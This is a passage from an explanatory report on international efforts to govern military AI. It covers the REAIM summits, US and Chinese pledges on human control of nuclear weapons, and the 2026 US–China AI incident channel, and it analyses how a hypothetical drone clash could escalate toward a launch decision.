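The endorsers held their first plenary in Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That October the United States voted against the kind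 of UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, objecting that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime". The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set no limit on the technology beyond "any lawful use".

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's June 2026 memorandum on speeding up military AI also ordered "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems across the national security agencies. Parts of the Declaration thus survive as domestic policy, without any promise to other countries. Their effect will depend partly on whether the Pentagon's testing office is cut as proposed.

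### From The Hague to A Coruña

The REAIM summits continued without American leadership, but with less support.

| Pledge | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

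The Seoul document brought back the idea of human control over nuclear weapons, and Just Security identifies that wording as China's main reason for refusing to endorse it. China evidently did not object to the principle in every setting, because Xi Jinping affirmed something very similar with Joe Biden two months later.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 signatories, including Pakistan and Ukraine but not Russia, India or Israel, in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

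REAIM (2026) is a little more specific on escalation than the Political Declaration. It links each system to the uses for which its owner has tested it, and encourages incident reporting. It also invites states to consider, on a voluntary basis, "crisis-communication arrangements" against unintended escalation. It leaves out nuclear weapons, although RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that an expert commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

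Several delegates blamed the small number of signatures on tension between the United States and its European allies, which made governments wary of joint statements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", the same problem the two drone commanders faced. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

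China's delegation told the summit that weapons must stay under human control and that the UN should have a role in making the rules. Its official statement, which Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates, gives no reason for not signing. Jin Liang, a *Beijing Daily* reporter, suggested that China found terms like "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in a Western lead. Jin thought that Washington wanted to protect its own lead and that both governments doubted anyone could verify compliance. If Jin and Afina are both right, making the next draft more precise would answer China's complaint about vague terms but put off some of the other states.

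Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that middle powers should carry on anyway. The Declaration's members had begun helping other militaries use AI safely, and the Netherlands and South Korea, which organized the summits, could take over that work. That might make accidents rarer in the countries they help, but it would not bring in the two militaries that worry people most.

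### The binding alternative

Campaigners for a treaty never liked the American approach, and an official of Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign now counts 98 states in favour of binding rules. But the UN talks run under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that their review conference failed to open treaty negotiations in November 2026 after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Experts will instead work on an "instrument" until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

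### Are the pledges worth having?

An obvious objection to pledges is that they bind only the states willing to make them. The Blaze reported that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the Declaration's endorsers "a hodgepodge of nations" and said that the most worrying countries were absent. Depp, who supports the Declaration, concedes that a pledge among states that already agree only records what they were going to do anyway.

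Much of the Declaration is worth following even if a rival doesn't, because it helps prevent accidents. A navy whose boats don't mistake flares for gunfire is safer and has better boats, whether or not its rival has signed. But limits on speed can be ruinous for a side that adopts them alone, as the capped drones showed, so a pledge to limit speed is worth little unless the rival makes it too. The Declaration doesn't address speed, which probably made it easier to sign but left the hardest part of the flash war problem unsolved.

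Horowitz and Scharre worry that if the pledges make states more open about testing, a rival could learn to test better and end up with more reliable weapons. They suggest sharing only how the testing process is organised, not the technical methods. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, go further and propose that the Declaration's endorsers exchange the results of evaluations and of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. They argue that such results show what a model does without revealing much about how its makers built it.

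They also think disclosure could help in a crisis. If a country has already disclosed a flaw that later causes an incident, its claim that the shot was a malfunction becomes easier to believe. That would ease one of the worst problems in a flash war, the difficulty of telling an accidental shot from an ordered one. But an enemy can also learn from the disclosure which flaw to exploit, and a government that fires on purpose can blame the flaw it disclosed.

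Better testing makes a rival's weapons more reliable. That increases the danger in a war the rival has planned, but reduces it in a tense encounter that neither government wants to turn into a war. A state could give priority to preventing unintended war by sharing what it knows about testing the functions that make a weapon hold fire or shut down, while withholding what it knows about making the weapon hit its target.

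## Human control of nuclear weapons and US–China warning channels

The United States dropped the nuclear clause from the 2023 Political Declaration, but it had already promised elsewhere to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons, and it later sought the same promise from China. A flash war between two nuclear powers might not stay conventional, because the fighting could damage the sensors and command links that their nuclear forces rely on. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, though they have published very little about it.

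### Two proposals from 2021

Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report proposed that nuclear states commit to human control of every launch decision and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms meant to return, such as drone bombers or robotic submarines. A ballistic missile has no crew either, but it stays in its silo until somebody decides to use it. A drone on patrol would carry its weapon for hours or weeks, when it could crash, lose contact or be seized by another country, as an American underwater drone was in 2016.

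The main objection to the first measure comes from states that fear losing their leaders in the opening minutes of a war. If a surprise strike could kill everyone with the authority to retaliate, a system that retaliates without them may be reassuring. The Soviet Union put something close to this, called Perimeter, into service in 1985. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and it would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

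Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter with no officers in the bunker, but the leadership did not adopt it. Perimeter as Hoffman describes it might therefore pass a test of human control, although the humans would be junior officers acting on sensor data. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait when a warning looks doubtful. This is a serious argument and would appeal most to a state with a small arsenal, but it depends on the sensors working and on nobody switching the system on too early. The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter the Americans.

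Horowitz and Scharre reply that a rival's cheating on a launch pledge would do little harm to the states that kept it. If one state secretly handed its launch decision to a machine, the other states' weapons would deter it just as well as before, and those states would gain nothing by automating their own launch decisions. They would face a higher risk of an accidental launch, but they would face that without a pledge too. By contrast, a cap on drone fire could ruin a force that kept to it alone.

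Cheating on the second measure could bring a bigger advantage, since an uncrewed submarine might patrol for longer and be harder to find. Compliance would also be difficult to check. The US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber to fly with or without a crew, and an observer on the ground could not tell whether it would carry a crew in a war. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with no crew, would probably fall outside the ban because it isn't designed to return.

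### The pledges of 2022 and 2024

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint commitment in 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warnings and analysis that reach a leader before the decision. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match the pledge.

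China took longer. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which leaders order, release or withhold nuclear weapons). The two leaders agreed only to hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. That July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

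The two presidents reached the agreement at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's account contained the same two points in nearly the same words, although the two governments often describe their meetings quite differently.

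The Lima statement is much narrower than the 2022 pledge. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not what informs that decision, so a state could keep to it while relying on AI to detect an attack and recommend a response. It also doesn't define human control or provide any way to check it. As far as outsiders can tell, neither government had to change anything. The statement is valuable because it put China's leader on record, which the earlier pledge had not done.

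In autumn 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The resolution urged nuclear states to declare that such systems would stay under human control and would not start a launch decision on their own. The United States and Russia both voted against it, even though the United States had promised much the same thing three years earlier.

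### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The 2026 talks began among economic officials. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. On 24 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing had agreed to an emergency hotline. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not confirm it and suggested asking the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

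Two days later, the White House confirmed a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. China confirmed both in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but used the term "artificial" intelligence. China's separate account of the leaders' meeting added that AI "must be kept under human control", but did not mention weapons.

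The two militaries separately promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention soon, according to Xinhua's list of the visit's results, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The visit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his full remarks, which also include a broader version of the agreement, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Only the broader version would cover a single drone opening fire, and a flash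 war would start with small operations. Even that version requires only that a human be "involved", which could mean a commander who approves whatever the system recommends.

No Chinese account confirms either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together so that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military operations. The longer Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), says Trump proposed more cooperation on super intelligence, farm goods and energy, but does not mention military AI either. Beijing may have agreed to more than it published, or it may have agreed to a general phrase that Bessent then made more specific.

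The two leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not define it. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

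It is also unclear whether the dialogue has properly begun. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said that work on a new round had started and that the two governments were building a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). But on 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for that month.

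### What a warning channel does

The model for such channels is the hotline of 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The new link used teleprinters, which gave leaders a text to study and avoided the misunderstandings of a hurried phone call. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Operators at both ends tested the link around the clock.

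The hotline proved useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could not tell why they had been sent. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going to investigate the attack, which explained the worrying movement before anyone had acted on a mistaken interpretation of it.

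In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of any unidentified objects picked up by their warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1987 they set up permanently staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to handle routine notifications, so the people at each end were used to hearing from each other.

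### Lines that rang unanswered

American and Chinese leaders have had a direct line since 1998, and their defence ministries agreed on another in 2008. American officials complain that the Chinese often don't answer. After the collision off Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach officials who did not return his calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room the few times the Americans had used them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, and Beijing refused.

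China has also cut off contact on purpose. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between military commanders and suspended the maritime safety meetings held under the 1998 agreement. Military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

Some Chinese officials object to crisis lines, comparing them to seat belts for a speeding driver. They argue that the United States will fly more spy planes along China's coast if it feels safer. The Chinese system may also discourage a quick answer, because an officer who picks up before the party leadership has settled its position takes a personal risk. Faster equipment would not resolve the officials' objection or remove the risk to the officer.

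Some calls have gone through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and assured him that the United States was not about to attack. Both times, the Chinese had reason to want reassurance. They may well answer a warning about AI if they are also frightened, but may be much less willing to if they blame the United States for the incident.

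### What the new channel leaves open

Nobody has said who will staff the AI channel. It was negotiated by a finance minister and an economic vice premier, neither of whom commands any weapons. The military memorandum could provide a second line, but a drone that fired by mistake would be both an AI incident and a military crisis. An official in Washington would have to choose a line without knowing whether officials in Beijing had chosen the same one.

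The 1971 agreement listed the events that required a call, but the United States and China have published no such list for AI. "Serious incidents" could include a stolen model, a cyberattack by a runaway program or a drone that opens fire, and the two sides may not have the same dangers in mind. Lonergan notes that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to the regime and the party, so Beijing might want a warning about things that Washington regards as free speech. Governments also have a reason not to report a failure, because doing so reveals a weakness and may force them to explain a system they would rather keep secret.

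The largest gap is weapons, which the published descriptions of the channel neither include nor exclude. If the channel is meant mainly for commercial AI models, it could work as intended and still not be used in a flash war.

Even a channel that covers weapons would be too slow during an exchange of fire, so it depends on some other safeguard to stop the firing first. In the invented drone battle, each force lost one drone every four seconds, so both would run out after 400 seconds, or less than seven minutes. If officials took ten minutes to find out that something was wrong, agree on a message and get it translated, all the drones would already be gone. If both forces had the ten-shot cap, the shooting would stop early, and the same message could still prevent a second round.

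The machines could send the warnings themselves. A boat that detected a fault in its own software could broadcast a warning within a second. But the other side's machines would need permission to act on the message, and an attacker could send a false one to gain time. A system that misread a flare as gunfire also wouldn't detect the error, so it would send no warning.

### From a clash of drones to a launch decision

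In an invented scenario, American and Chinese drones fire on each other near a disputed reef. Software on both sides widens the fight, as in Defense One's cyber example, and begins to strike the radars and satellites that guide the drones. One of the satellites hit also detects missile launches, and its owner's AI system, which combines warning data, treats the loss as a sign of a coming nuclear strike. A second program, which advises the leadership, ranks an early launch near the top of the options because the missiles may not survive a delay. The leader has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

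| Step | 2022 pledge (US, Britain, France) | 2024 statement (US, China) | Bessent's account, November 2026 (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones exchange fire | No | No | Only in the "any military decisions" version |
| Strikes on radars and satellites | No | No | Yes, if they count as major |
| AI reads the warning data | Yes | No | Unclear |
| AI advises the leader | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Decision to launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

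The pledges are strongest at the last step, the decision to launch, where governments need them least because few leaders want to give that decision to a machine. They are weakest at the start. In between, the United States has promised to keep humans involved in warning and advising leaders, but China has made no such promise in public. That gap is likely to matter more over time. The Pentagon reports that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. This would leave only minutes to check a warning, which would add to the temptation to let software do the checking.

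In the example, the leader could order a launch without breaking any promise in the table's 2024 column, because a human would still make the decision. But all the information behind that decision would come from machines. Stanislav Petrov's judgment in 1983 was useful because he had grounds to doubt the new warning system and enough independence to act on that doubt. A stronger pledge would protect both for the people who handle warnings today. It might require at least one source of warning that doesn't pass through the AI, or forbid software to recommend a launch. Neither measure would require an inspector, and Horowitz and Scharre's argument about cheating implies that a state could adopt them without waiting for its rivals.

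### How much to expect from the talks

Lonergan holds the 2026 agreements to a modest standard, judging them as confidence-building measures, which should make the two rivals less opaque to each other. They are not arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power. She also sees some common ground, since a 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, a concern close to that of American analysts. Bessent likewise insisted that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding.

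By Lonergan's standard, the dialogue could be useful without producing a treaty if it made something clearer. So far the two governments have not even published a common description of what they agreed on military AI. Horowitz and Kahn judged more broadly in 2026 that armed forces were adopting AI faster than governments were cooperating on it. The autumn's agreements do little to change that, because they have not yet produced a procedure that an officer on either side could follow.

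Russia joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 Lima statement, and the latest opportunity for a pledge of human control that included Russia did not produce one. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint peace declaration affirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The new dialogue could still take up human control, and the Lima wording would be an obvious starting point because two of the three governments have already accepted it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
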